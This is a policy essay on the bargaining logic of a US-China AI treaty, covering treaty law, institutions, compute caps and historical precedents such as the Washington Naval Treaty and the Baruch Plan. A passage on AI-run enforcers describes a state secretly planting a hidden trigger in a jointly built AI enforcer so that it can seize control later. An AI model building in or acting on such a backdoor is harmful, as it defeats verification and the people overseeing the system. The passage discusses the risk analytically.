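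If computing power helps a country build better AI, and better AI helps it obtain more computing power, AI could be like the second case. Before signing a treaty that took some of its chips, the weaker side would then have to consider all the later treaties that the loss would make possible. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon (1995), the Finnish government refused largely because it expected him to use the new position to demand more. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wanted to avoid it.

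Lock-in gives governments another reason to delay. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon shows that when states care a lot about the future, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each side has more to gain by holding out for better terms. Suppose that by holding out for a year, a government would lose 20% of one year's benefits but increase its share by five percentage points. Over a two-year treaty, the larger share adds up to 10% of a year's benefits, which is less than the government lost by waiting. Over a 50-year treaty, it adds up to 250%. Two governments that would quickly agree on a short treaty might therefore argue for years over a permanent one.

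### Chinese reasons for not signing

If both sides agree on the odds, the weaker side should be more eager to sign early. China's behaviour on AI only partly fits this. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that China began promoting international cooperation on AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and that its diplomats have raised the idea of pausing development. Yet China has resisted detailed talks with the United States. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent senior security officials and technical experts, but China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

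The Economist also cites Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that strategists in China tend to distrust deals with a country whose technology is better than theirs. Because of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, he says, officials also fear that a deal could hold back China's development or keep it permanently in second place. Zhao told Panda (2020), in *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*, that most Chinese geopolitical strategists do not expect arms control to stabilise relations with Washington and see it as a tool that the stronger party often uses to undermine the weaker one's security. He added that many parts of the Chinese bureaucracy can block a proposal and that few people in it have experience of designing one.

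This distrust is reasonable if the leader intends to use a treaty to stay ahead. In *View From Beijing* (2020), Zhao asked why Beijing would help if Washington kept presenting arms control as a tool for competing with China. When American officials publicly make arguments like Anthropic's for negotiating from strength, they could therefore make the weaker side less willing to sign.

China's position on nuclear weapons is easier to explain with Fearon's model than with Forethought's. China has far fewer warheads than the United States but has been building them quickly. Zhao told Panda that one reason Washington wanted talks in 2020 was that Beijing was rapidly narrowing the gap in overall military power. On that account, the leader expected to lose ground and wanted a treaty, while the weaker side expected to gain ground and refused. China also benefited from New START's limits on American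 and Russian weapons without accepting any itself.

That treaty expired in February 2026, and China still would not negotiate. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* attributes this to Beijing's belief that a stronger arsenal will force American officials to treat China as a peer. A government that believes this should expect better terms later. In The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026), Zhao instead says that American actions towards Venezuela, Iran and Greenland had reduced international pressure on Beijing, leaving it little incentive to respond to Washington.

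Zhao's account leaves room for China to accept some agreements. In 2020, he thought Beijing was quite interested in measures to manage military crises and prevent accidental escalation, and he advised Washington to propose concrete ones. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 is close to what he described, and it does not limit Chinese capability. He also thought a more ambitious deal would require the United States to discuss the American systems that worried Beijing, starting with missile defence.

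### American reasons for not signing

American opponents of an AI treaty often argue that a country in the lead should not limit itself. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, call it "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands" with binding constraints while it has a clear advantage. They favour dialogue on safety but expect illiberal states to break their promises whenever their security or prosperity is at stake. They argue that if American companies accepted new limits, other countries would use the time to catch up or move ahead.

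R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the Beijing summit in May 2026, makes much the same case under the subtitle "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". Thierer works at R Street, so the two pieces are not independent. The institute recommends permanent communication and voluntary norms, but warns that discussions can drift into enforceable limits. Its main concern is cheating. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but R Street sees no equivalent for AI, and thinks a research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same as one that violated it. It points out that the Soviet Union began a huge secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the convention that banned such weapons.

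*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) goes further and argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and that it intends to cheat. If this is right, the weaker side does want to sign early, as Forethought's model predicts, but its eagerness is a reason for the leader to be wary. A weaker side that planned to comply would also be keen to sign, however, so the leader cannot tell from eagerness alone whether its rival plans to cheat.

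These arguments are strongest against a treaty that the United States would observe and China could secretly break. They are weaker against terms that both sides can check, such as limits on large stocks of chips, and against terms that restrict China more than the United States. They also depend on the United States keeping its lead if it signs nothing. A leader that expects to be overtaken anyway has to compare the treaty with being behind and having no agreement.

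In News Times' *Will Trump and Xi Try to Slow the AI Arms Race* (2026), Scott Singer, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Washington was at first relaxed about including China in discussions of AI safety, partly because it was confident of its technological lead. Its attitude hardened in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model and showed that the gap was smaller than American officials had thought. If leaders became more willing to deal as their lead shrank, one would expect the opposite. But letting a rival into discussions commits a leader to much less than accepting limits does, so a confident leader could be relaxed about talks and still refuse limits.

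### When the two sides disagree about who is gaining

Forethought's result requires both powers to hold the same beliefs about the odds. A dispute over *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal to control AI, shows how easily this could fail. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, expects China to join because the United States will have a large and growing lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the scenario, puts the American lead in models at about eight months, and the critic doubts that China would see it as a mortal threat. The lead might narrow or be too small for dominance, and even if it were large enough, Beijing might not recognise this in time. China is ahead in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies, and the critic finds it hard to imagine such a confident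 power accepting one of the most invasive deals in history to prevent its downfall.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, conceded in reply that the argument that China would want a deal would be significantly weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the United States would then be more likely to want one, since the side that is falling behind generally has more reason to sign. That is true if both sides agree about who is falling behind, but if each believes it is gaining, neither has that reason to sign.

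Forethought's numbers can illustrate how this blocks an early deal. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.8, but the weaker side puts the leader's chance at 0.6. The two sides still have a great deal to gain compared with racing. The leader would accept any share above 1,585 units and the weaker side any share above 40, which leaves 8,375 to divide.

But suppose also that each is sure next year's models will prove it right, and that they will then sign a deal that splits the surplus equally. The leader expects to get 5,789 units next year, and the weaker side expects to get 4,894. Neither will accept less today, and together they want 10,683 units when there are only 10,000. So both wait, although each would much rather have a deal than race. The weaker side has no reason to pay the leader to sign early, because it does not expect to lose anything by waiting. If the race might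 end before next year, both sides would be more willing to compromise.

Talking does not always settle such a disagreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon writes, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan repeatedly offered compromises in 1903, and Russia refused to make real concessions. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. Governments may face the same problem with advanced AI, because showing a rival an unreleased model could reveal how to copy it or defend against it.

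In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire proposes to settle the disagreement by widening the American lead. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Joe Biden's National Security Council staff, argues that no effective safety agreement is possible while Beijing thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for cheating. He estimates that much stricter export controls could extend the lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. China would then be more likely to see an agreement as in its interest, even one that put only modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect cheating.

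The plan addresses the weaker side's reasons for waiting, but it could give the leader more reason to wait. In Forethought's model, the surplus shrinks as the leader's chance of winning grows, and a leader 24 months ahead may see little need to accept even modest limits. The plan could also fail to change Chinese beliefs. McGuire notes that Chinese military strategists already describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they say Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Stricter controls would give them more evidence for this view, and they might conclude that China should develop its own chips faster and negotiate only after it has caught up.

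## What makes treaty terms last

A treaty signed when a power's lead is near its peak will probably outlast that lead, and the commitment problem returns once the weaker side catches up. The terms could still hold, mainly through international law, shared institutions, limits on what the weaker side may build, and enforcement by AI systems. One way to test each of these is to suppose that the leader grows weaker, or that it stays strong but a new government no longer wants the treaty.

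### What the law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969, contains the general rules on how treaties end (FCDO, 1980). The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it. It does accept much of the convention as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties helps treaty terms last by limiting when a state can leave. Under article 42, a state may leave a treaty only as the treaty itself or the convention provides. Article 54 lets it leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on withdrawal, article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least 12 months' notice.

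A leading power that wants to lock in its terms should expressly forbid withdrawal. If the treaty merely omits an exit clause, the weaker side could later argue that a right to leave was implied. The two governments could still agree to end the treaty at any time, so the law can only stop one of them from leaving without the other's consent.

Article 52 makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. A treaty that China signed because the United States had threatened to bomb its data centres would probably be void. The article covers only force, so a treaty that a state signed to escape export controls or sanctions would normally remain valid. It also does not specify how explicit a threat must be. In Fearon's model, each side's chance of winning a war shapes the terms even if nobody mentions war, and it would be hard to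 call every such bargain coerced.

Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to challenge a treaty on several grounds, including fraud and changed circumstances, if it learns the facts and then carries on as though the treaty were valid. The rule does not cover coercion. A weaker state that signed under threat of attack could therefore comply for 30 years, catch up, and then declare that the treaty had never been valid. This gives a leader that wants lasting terms a legal reason not to threaten force.

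The weaker side could instead argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state that argued it had caught up would probably fail two of these conditions. A leader that hurries to sign near its peak expects its lead to shrink, so it is hard to claim that nobody foresaw the change. Catching up also doesn't transform the obligation, since a promise to own no more than 100,000 advanced chips requires the same thing of a strong state as of a weak one. A state would have a better case if it had promised to let inspectors examine every computer running advanced AI when that meant a few dozen data centres, and the promise later came to cover every phone in the country.

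The easiest legal way out of a treaty may be to accuse the other side of cheating. Under article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to end or suspend it. A false accusation is difficult to disprove if compliance can't easily be observed.

A court might never settle the argument. A state that wants to leave on one of these grounds must notify the other party and normally wait three months. If the other party objects and they find no solution within a year, either can take the dispute to a five-person conciliation commission, which hears both sides and makes proposals. Under these rules, either party can go to the International Court of Justice only if the dispute concerns a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that no treaty may override.

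Nothing in the convention compels a powerful state to comply. If the leader weakens, a rival that breaks the treaty mainly risks damage to its reputation and whatever retaliation the leader can still manage. A treaty with no exit clause legally binds the leader as tightly as the weaker side, but the leader's strength makes it freer to leave in practice.

### Restraint in exchange for consent

A leader can also try to give the weaker side reasons to stay. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2001) studied the settlements that follow major wars, when the winner suddenly has far more power than anyone else. The winner can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. To win their consent, the leader practises *strategic restraint*, accepting limits on its own power, usually by tying itself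 into joint institutions such as alliances.

Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution. Under a constitution, a party that wins an election cannot use its victory to stay in office permanently, so the losers can accept defeat without risking everything. International institutions that similarly "limit the returns to power" make it safer for weak states to join an order led by a strong one. In return, the leading state gets rules that may keep favouring it after its power declines.

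Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power makes this exchange easier, because the leader can give up more in the short term and the weaker states have more to fear if nothing restrains it. In Forethought's model, the surplus shrinks as the lead grows. The two accounts seem to conflict because their leaders expect different futures. Forethought's leader, once far ahead, expects to win nearly everything and keep it, so it has little to insure against, whereas Ikenberry's leader expects its advantage to fade and wants to secure later benefits while it can. Which account fits AI better depends on whether a large lead would become permanent.

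The theory fits a treaty between the United States and its allies better than one between the United States and China. Ikenberry thinks that democracies make more credible commitments, partly because other governments can see how they make decisions and can try to influence those decisions. His strongest case is the American-led order among industrial democracies after 1945. He acknowledges that a weaker state that expects the leader to decline might prefer to wait for a better deal. China has behaved in roughly this way on nuclear weapons.

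His account does include one rival outside the order, the Soviet Union. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO with little resistance partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. If he is right, restraint among allies can also reassure an adversary. But the Soviet Union was in steep decline and had few good alternatives, so the case is weak evidence of how a rival that expects to grow would respond.

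Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's explanation of how victors have used restraint but doubted that institutions limit a dominant state. Jervis, Nau and Schweller debated the argument the next year in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Nau quotes Schweller's central objection, that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". A strong state can use an institution it controls to bind weaker states, but an institution independent of the strong state lacks the power to bind it. Schweller thinks Western institutions lasted because their members shared values and trusted American intentions. On his view, the peace produced the durable institutions, and a US-China institution would lack that trust.

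Robert Jervis agrees that an institution cannot stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but he argues that it may already have changed what they want and what they are able to do. Officials get used to working through it, and domestic groups come to depend on it. For instance, the postwar trade agreement known as GATT lowered tariffs, which increased trade and, in turn, domestic support for more trade. This prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization. Schweller proposed testing such claims by checking whether states depart from an institution's rules more or less often as the dominant state declines. If they depart more often, the dominant state's power was the main reason they had followed the rules.

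Critics also dispute how much restraint the United States showed. Porter (2018) argues that the country did not bind itself to the rules of the order it led, and that coercion contributed much to the order's successes and failures.

American policy under Trump tests what happens when a leading power stays strong but changes its mind about the terms it set. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) re-examined the book's arguments partly in light of what he called the administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. By February 2026 he thought the order had become more likely to collapse. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben 2026), he said that the administration was actively trying to dismantle it, but that its institutions are "very hard to kill". A president can hollow out NATO, but the United States cannot formally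 leave without an act of Congress, and other members can keep an institution running in the hope that a later administration will return. Ikenberry expects mistrust to persist anyway, because other governments now know that a president like Trump can come back.

This evidence favours Schweller on whether institutions bind the strong. An American law keeps the United States formally in NATO, and Congress could repeal it. An AI treaty might last longer if leaving it required a vote in Congress, but this would protect it only against a president acting alone. China has no independent legislature that could offer a similar assurance.

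### Limits on the means of catching up

Law and institutions leave the weaker side free to grow, so it may later become strong enough to overturn the terms. A treaty that caps its growth addresses this commitment problem directly by keeping it too weak to do so.

Suppose the leader has ten times as many advanced chips as its rival. Without a treaty, the leader's stock would grow by 50% a year and the rival's would double each year. The ratio of the leader's stock to the rival's after t years would be 10 × (1.5 ÷ 2)ᵗ, so the rival would catch up in eight years. The table shows how different limits would change this.

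| Treaty terms | Leader's advantage today | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Both stocks frozen, or both growing at the same rate | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Only the rival's stock frozen | 10 to 1 | 51 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

At this point lock-in becomes entrenchment. The treaty preserves the lead, and the lead then helps to preserve the treaty.

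A cap is also more durable if it takes a long time to undo. Jervis observes that a government facing a decision can use only the tools it already has. He argues that Germany has no nuclear weapons today in large part because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group met many of West Germany's needs for security and status decades ago. If a capped state needed three years to build its own chip factories and inspectors noticed the construction within six months, the leader would have two and a half years to respond. If the state could get the same computing power within weeks by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, the leader would have almost no warning.

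The German case also suggests that a cap lasts longer if the capped state gets something it values in return. West Germany gained an ally's protection and a role in nuclear planning. A cap that offered China neither security nor status would give it a lasting reason to look for a way out.

AI capability depends on software as well as chips. If the capped side's software became twice as efficient each year relative to the leader's, the gain would offset a tenfold disadvantage in chips in a little over three years. To preserve the lead for decades, a treaty would have to restrict research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to inspect.

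A cap protects the treaty from the weaker side's growth, but not from a leader that changes its mind. It may even increase that danger, because the more completely a treaty disarms the weaker side, the less able that side is to punish a broken promise. Suppose China accepted a permanent cap in return for access to American models, and a later American government cut off the access. China could end the treaty under article 60 but would still be years behind. A weaker side that foresees this will want its benefits early, or will insist on limits that also leave the leader vulnerable.

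### Institutions that AI systems run

Advanced AI might be able to keep terms in force even after the people who agreed to them die or change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

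An institution that upholds a treaty would first need a reliable record of its goals. Computers can store several copies of the record and go by the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of error, three copies give a wrong majority about once in 3,400 cases and five copies about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in many places protects them against local disasters. A written treaty becomes ambiguous as technology changes, since negotiators in 2026 cannot say how a limit on "chips" should apply to hardware that nobody has invented. An AI system could question the negotiators at length about what they meant. Whenever a dispute arose, later officials could start a fresh copy of the system and ask it how the terms apply.

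The institution would also need staff who stay loyal to its goals. Human officials have their own aims, and their successors may have different views. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI staff could avoid this drift. The institution could test them in simulated crises, regularly reset them to an earlier state, and use copies that have seen less new information to check their decisions. If some argument kept changing the systems' judgement, the institution could stop them from considering it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy altogether.

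Finally, nobody else must be able to destroy the institution. The argument assumes that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most major powers agreed to create it. It could then run enough loyal AI systems to watch every person if necessary. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall a lot.

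Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible but do not say how likely anyone is to build one. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. Loyalty is the most speculative step because, although engineers already use error correction, no one has kept an AI system's goals fixed through decades of learning. They also concede that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling human beings.

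*Until the stars burn out*, an online essay, objects that even a tiny yearly chance of collapse adds up over long periods. If the chance is k each year, a locked-in state lasts 1/k years on average. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about 7 in 10 million.

The objection is weaker if the risk keeps falling. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could start out fairly stable and invest in becoming more stable. If the yearly risk begins at 2% and halves every ten years, the risks add up to a finite total, and the institution has about a two-in-three chance of never collapsing. But some risks, such as war with an outside power, might eventually stop falling.

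A treaty can matter even if it lasts only decades. An agreement signed in 2026 with a constant 2% risk of ending each year has about a 34% chance of still being in force in 2080. If AI enforcement cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to 95%.

### AI enforcement between two rivals

If the United States and China signed a treaty, there would be no dominant institution above them to enforce it. Forethought considers how two such powers could enforce a deal to share resources if breaking it might give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Reputation and sanctions would not be enough, because a state about to dominate its rivals could ignore both.

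One option is for the two powers to grow in step, keeping the agreed ratio between them and retaliating against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 5 a year to each side. Cheating brings 10 in the first year, but retaliation then reduces the cheater's income to 3 a year. If next year's income counts for 90% as much as this year's, keeping the deal is worth 50 in total and cheating 37, so both sides comply. If next year's counts for only half as much, cheating is the better choice, by 13 to 10. And if cheating wins outright and brings 10 every year, even a patient state prefers it, by 100 to 50.

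Growth in step therefore suits powers that are nearly equal. If the leader has a large advantage, a single violation might be enough to make it dominant, so the weaker side would have little reason to trust the arrangement. Forethought notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with a related problem by limiting defences, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other. The AI equivalent would be for each power to leave the other a way to disable its systems. But a state might be able to assemble the technology for an AI breakaway in secret, whereas satellites and inspectors could monitor nuclear forces.

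Another option is for each state to build an AI system that enforces the deal even against its own government. The system might retaliate automatically if the rival cheated, even when its government would rather back down, or it might damage its own country if its government cheated. Forethought compares the first version to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but imagines AI responding in proportion to small violations. Each state would have to verify that the other's system worked as described, which could be as hard as verifying the treaty itself. Automatic retaliation would also make a false alarm more dangerous, because the government could not hold back.

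The two powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter both of them. If humans commanded this force, each power would have an overwhelming incentive to capture or influence it. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be resistant to tampering and easy to verify. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a related testing problem, in which an AI system behaves well except when it receives an input that is easy to recognise but that testers cannot produce. A state that secretly built in such a trigger could take over the enforcer years later. Tools for reading a system's internal computations might reveal the trigger, but they would have to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. The enforcer would also need to observe both countries closely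 enough to notice violations.

Forethought also suggests that the powers could merge some functions, as European Union members did with trade policy, or develop frontier AI jointly. Each would then lose a lot by leaving. But the leader would have to share the technology behind its advantage, which would tend to end its lead.

A working enforcer would keep the terms in place even if the leader weakened or changed its mind. No government has built one, and Forethought is unsure that such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not. Governments that sign early would also be committing themselves while the technology for enforcing the deal is still untested. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that AI progress will start to accelerate explosively within ten years, and predicts that many new ways to make arrangements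 last would then arrive in quick succession.

Governments could therefore sign a treaty that relies at first on law, inspections and caps, and add AI enforcement later. The treaty would then already be in force when they decided how hard its terms should be to change, and by that time the caps might have made one government much stronger than the other.

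## What became of terms set by dominant powers

Dominant powers have often tried to hold others to lasting terms. Five of the best-known attempts are the treaties that Western powers forced on China from 1842, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United Nations Charter of 1945, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Terms can last for a century and still harm the people who live under them, so how long each set lasted does not show who gained from it.

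| Case | The lead at the time | What the terms fixed | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties with China | Britain could defeat China wherever its ships could reach | Low tariffs, foreign courts, open ports | About 85 years for tariffs, 100 for British and American courts |
| Washington Naval Treaty | The United States could outbuild any rival | A 5:5:3 ratio in battleships | Almost 15 years |
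| UN Charter | The main victors of a world war wrote the rules | A veto for five states | 81 years so far |
| American atomic plan | 11 bombs to none | Nothing, because the Soviet Union refused | Never in force |
| NPT | Five states had tested nuclear weapons | Membership of the nuclear club | 56 years so far |

### The unequal treaties with China

In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain had something close to a decisive strategic advantage along China's coast and rivers. Its steamships could tow sailing warships upriver against wind and current. In July 1842 a British force took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut the main grain route to Beijing. The fleet then anchored off Nanking, and Chinese officials signed the Treaty of Nanking aboard a British warship on 29 August.

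The 1842 Treaty of Nanking gave Britain Hong Kong Island, 21 million silver dollars and access to five ports. Agreements the next year added the terms that China later found hardest to remove. They held Chinese tariffs on most goods to roughly 5% and put British subjects in China under British rather than Chinese courts, an arrangement known as *extraterritoriality*. They also included a *most-favoured-nation* clause, which gave Britain any privilege that China later granted to another country. The United States and France obtained similar treaties in 1844.

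The most-favoured-nation clauses did much to make these terms last. Whenever one power won a new concession, the others received it too and gave nothing in return. By the early 20th century more than a dozen countries had extraterritorial rights in China. A country that gave them up alone would have put its own merchants at a disadvantage, so each had a reason to wait for the rest. Britain promised in 1902 to surrender its rights once Britain itself judged that China had reformed its legal system.

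A second war, from 1856 to 1860, made the terms harsher. Britain and France got China to open more ports, let them keep diplomats in Beijing, and legalise opium imports.

China recovered control of its tariffs between 1928 and 1930. The United States and Britain signed treaties giving up their extraterritorial rights on 11 January 1943, when both were allied with China against Japan. Japan occupied most of the treaty ports by then, so the two powers lost little that they could still use. China was still weaker than either power, but the terms ended partly because the two governments needed its help in the war and partly because Chinese nationalists had made the rights increasingly hard to keep.

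Japan accepted terms similar to China's, from mostly the same powers, in 1858. It then rewrote its legal codes on Western lines and built a modern army and navy. Foreign courts lost their jurisdiction there in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Extraterritoriality lasted about 40 years in Japan and 100 in China. The two countries differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that how fast the weaker side grows stronger can affect how long terms last more than anything in the treaty text.

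Foreign merchants, including those who sold opium, gained most from the treaties. The Chinese government gained steady revenue from a foreign-run customs service, though much of it went to pay foreign loans and war indemnities. Shanghai grew into one of Asia's main ports. But for about 85 years China could not raise tariffs to protect new industries, and a Chinese victim of a foreigner's crime had to seek justice from that foreigner's consul. The terms lasted, and on the whole they served the powers that imposed them. Tong Zhao's account suggests that they still affect Chinese attitudes to arms control. Today, Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would void a treaty imposed by force.

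### The Washington Naval Treaty

The American naval advantage in 1921 was money and shipyards more than existing ships. Britain's navy was still at least as strong, but the United States had begun a building programme that would have put it ahead within a few years. Japan was trying to keep up, spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American *capital ships* (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan keep capital ship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, which would limit Japan to 60% of the American total, though Japan wanted 70%.

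American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the Japanese delegation's cables. Late in November they decoded instructions from Tokyo that allowed the delegates to retreat to 65% and then, if they had to, to 60% in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes now knew the least that Japan would accept. He held out, and Japan accepted 60% in December. The final limits were 525,000 tons for the United States and 315,000 for Japan, so the ten percentage points that Japan gave up came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

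In exchange, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or Hong Kong, which made it hard for either to fight a war near Japan. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, thought his country could not win a building race against the United States. If he was right, the ratio gave Japan a larger navy relative to the American one than it would have had without a treaty, and it restrained the leading power more than it locked in that power's advantage.

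The treaty capped total tonnage for capital ships and aircraft carriers. It limited the size of individual cruisers but not how many a country could build, so competition moved to cruisers. A 1930 conference in London extended the limits to cruisers and other ships. Japan was allowed tonnage equal to about 70% of America's in some classes but only 60% in heavy cruisers, and many of its officers were furious. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, and he died of his wounds the next year.

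The Washington treaty was to run until the end of 1936, and to continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan asked for equality, failed to get it, and gave notice on 29 December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

Japan had not caught up with the United States when it left the treaty. The American economy was still several times larger, and in 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of about 70% in the US Navy. Officers who had opposed the ratio from the start had gained influence in the Japanese government, and Japan left because its leaders had come to see an inferior ratio as intolerable. This differs from most accounts of the commitment problem, which expect the weaker side to break terms once it is strong enough.

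For a decade the treaty saved all three governments a great deal of money, and the United States gained naval equality with Britain without building for it. The benefits for others are less clear. The limits on fortifications left Japan dominant in its own part of the Pacific, and it invaded Manchuria in 1931, though it might have done so anyway.

### The veto in the United Nations Charter

The UN Charter created a Security Council that can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its five permanent members are China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States, and each can veto any decision that isn't procedural.

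The dominant power that set this term was a winning coalition. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on the voting rule, including the veto, at Yalta in February 1945, before delegates from 50 countries met in San Francisco to negotiate the Charter. Many smaller states objected to the veto at San Francisco, and Australia led an attempt to narrow it. The great powers replied that there would be no organisation without the veto. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates to show what they would be doing if they voted the veto down.

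Article 108 of the UN Charter protects the veto from later majorities. Two-thirds of the members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it. If 192 of the UN's 193 members ratified an amendment to abolish the veto and France refused, the veto would remain.

Other parts of the Charter have been easier to change. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15 by adding four members without a veto. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change by 1965. Pressure from the majority can evidently move the permanent members when the change doesn't threaten their veto.

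The veto has survived large shifts in power. Britain and France lost their empires, the Soviet Union broke up, and the Communist government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971. Germany, Japan and India still have no permanent seat. As in Gruber's account of institutions, a state that dislikes this arrangement can do little about it, because the other members can carry on without that state. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, but the Council kept working, and Indonesia returned the following year.

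The five permanent members of the UN Security Council clearly gained from the veto, but whether other countries did depends on what would have happened without it. The League of Nations, which preceded the UN, never included the United States and lost Germany, Japan and Italy in the 1930s, while no permanent member has left the UN. The veto also stops the Council from ordering a war against a nuclear power. Yet it has protected permanent members that used force, as when Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. There has been no war between great powers on the scale of the two world wars since 1945, but nuclear weapons appeared in the same year as the veto, so their effects are hard to separate.

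### An offer made under nuclear monopoly

In 1946, a year after the San Francisco conference, the United States proposed an exception to the veto. It had 11 nuclear weapons that year, according to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and no other country had any. Of the five cases, this one is closest to a treaty on advanced AI, because the leader in a new and possibly decisive technology was negotiating with its main rival.

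Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium supplies onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. In return, according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only after the system of control was working and penalties were in place. No country could use its veto to escape punishment.

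The order of the plan's steps mattered as much as its final goal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan called for an early survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. Washington could have collected this information and then abandoned the process with little loss, an option they call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium, and that the plan asked it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

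The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Like the American proposal, the plan required the other side to give up its advantage first. The Americans would have given up their bombs with no reliable way to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

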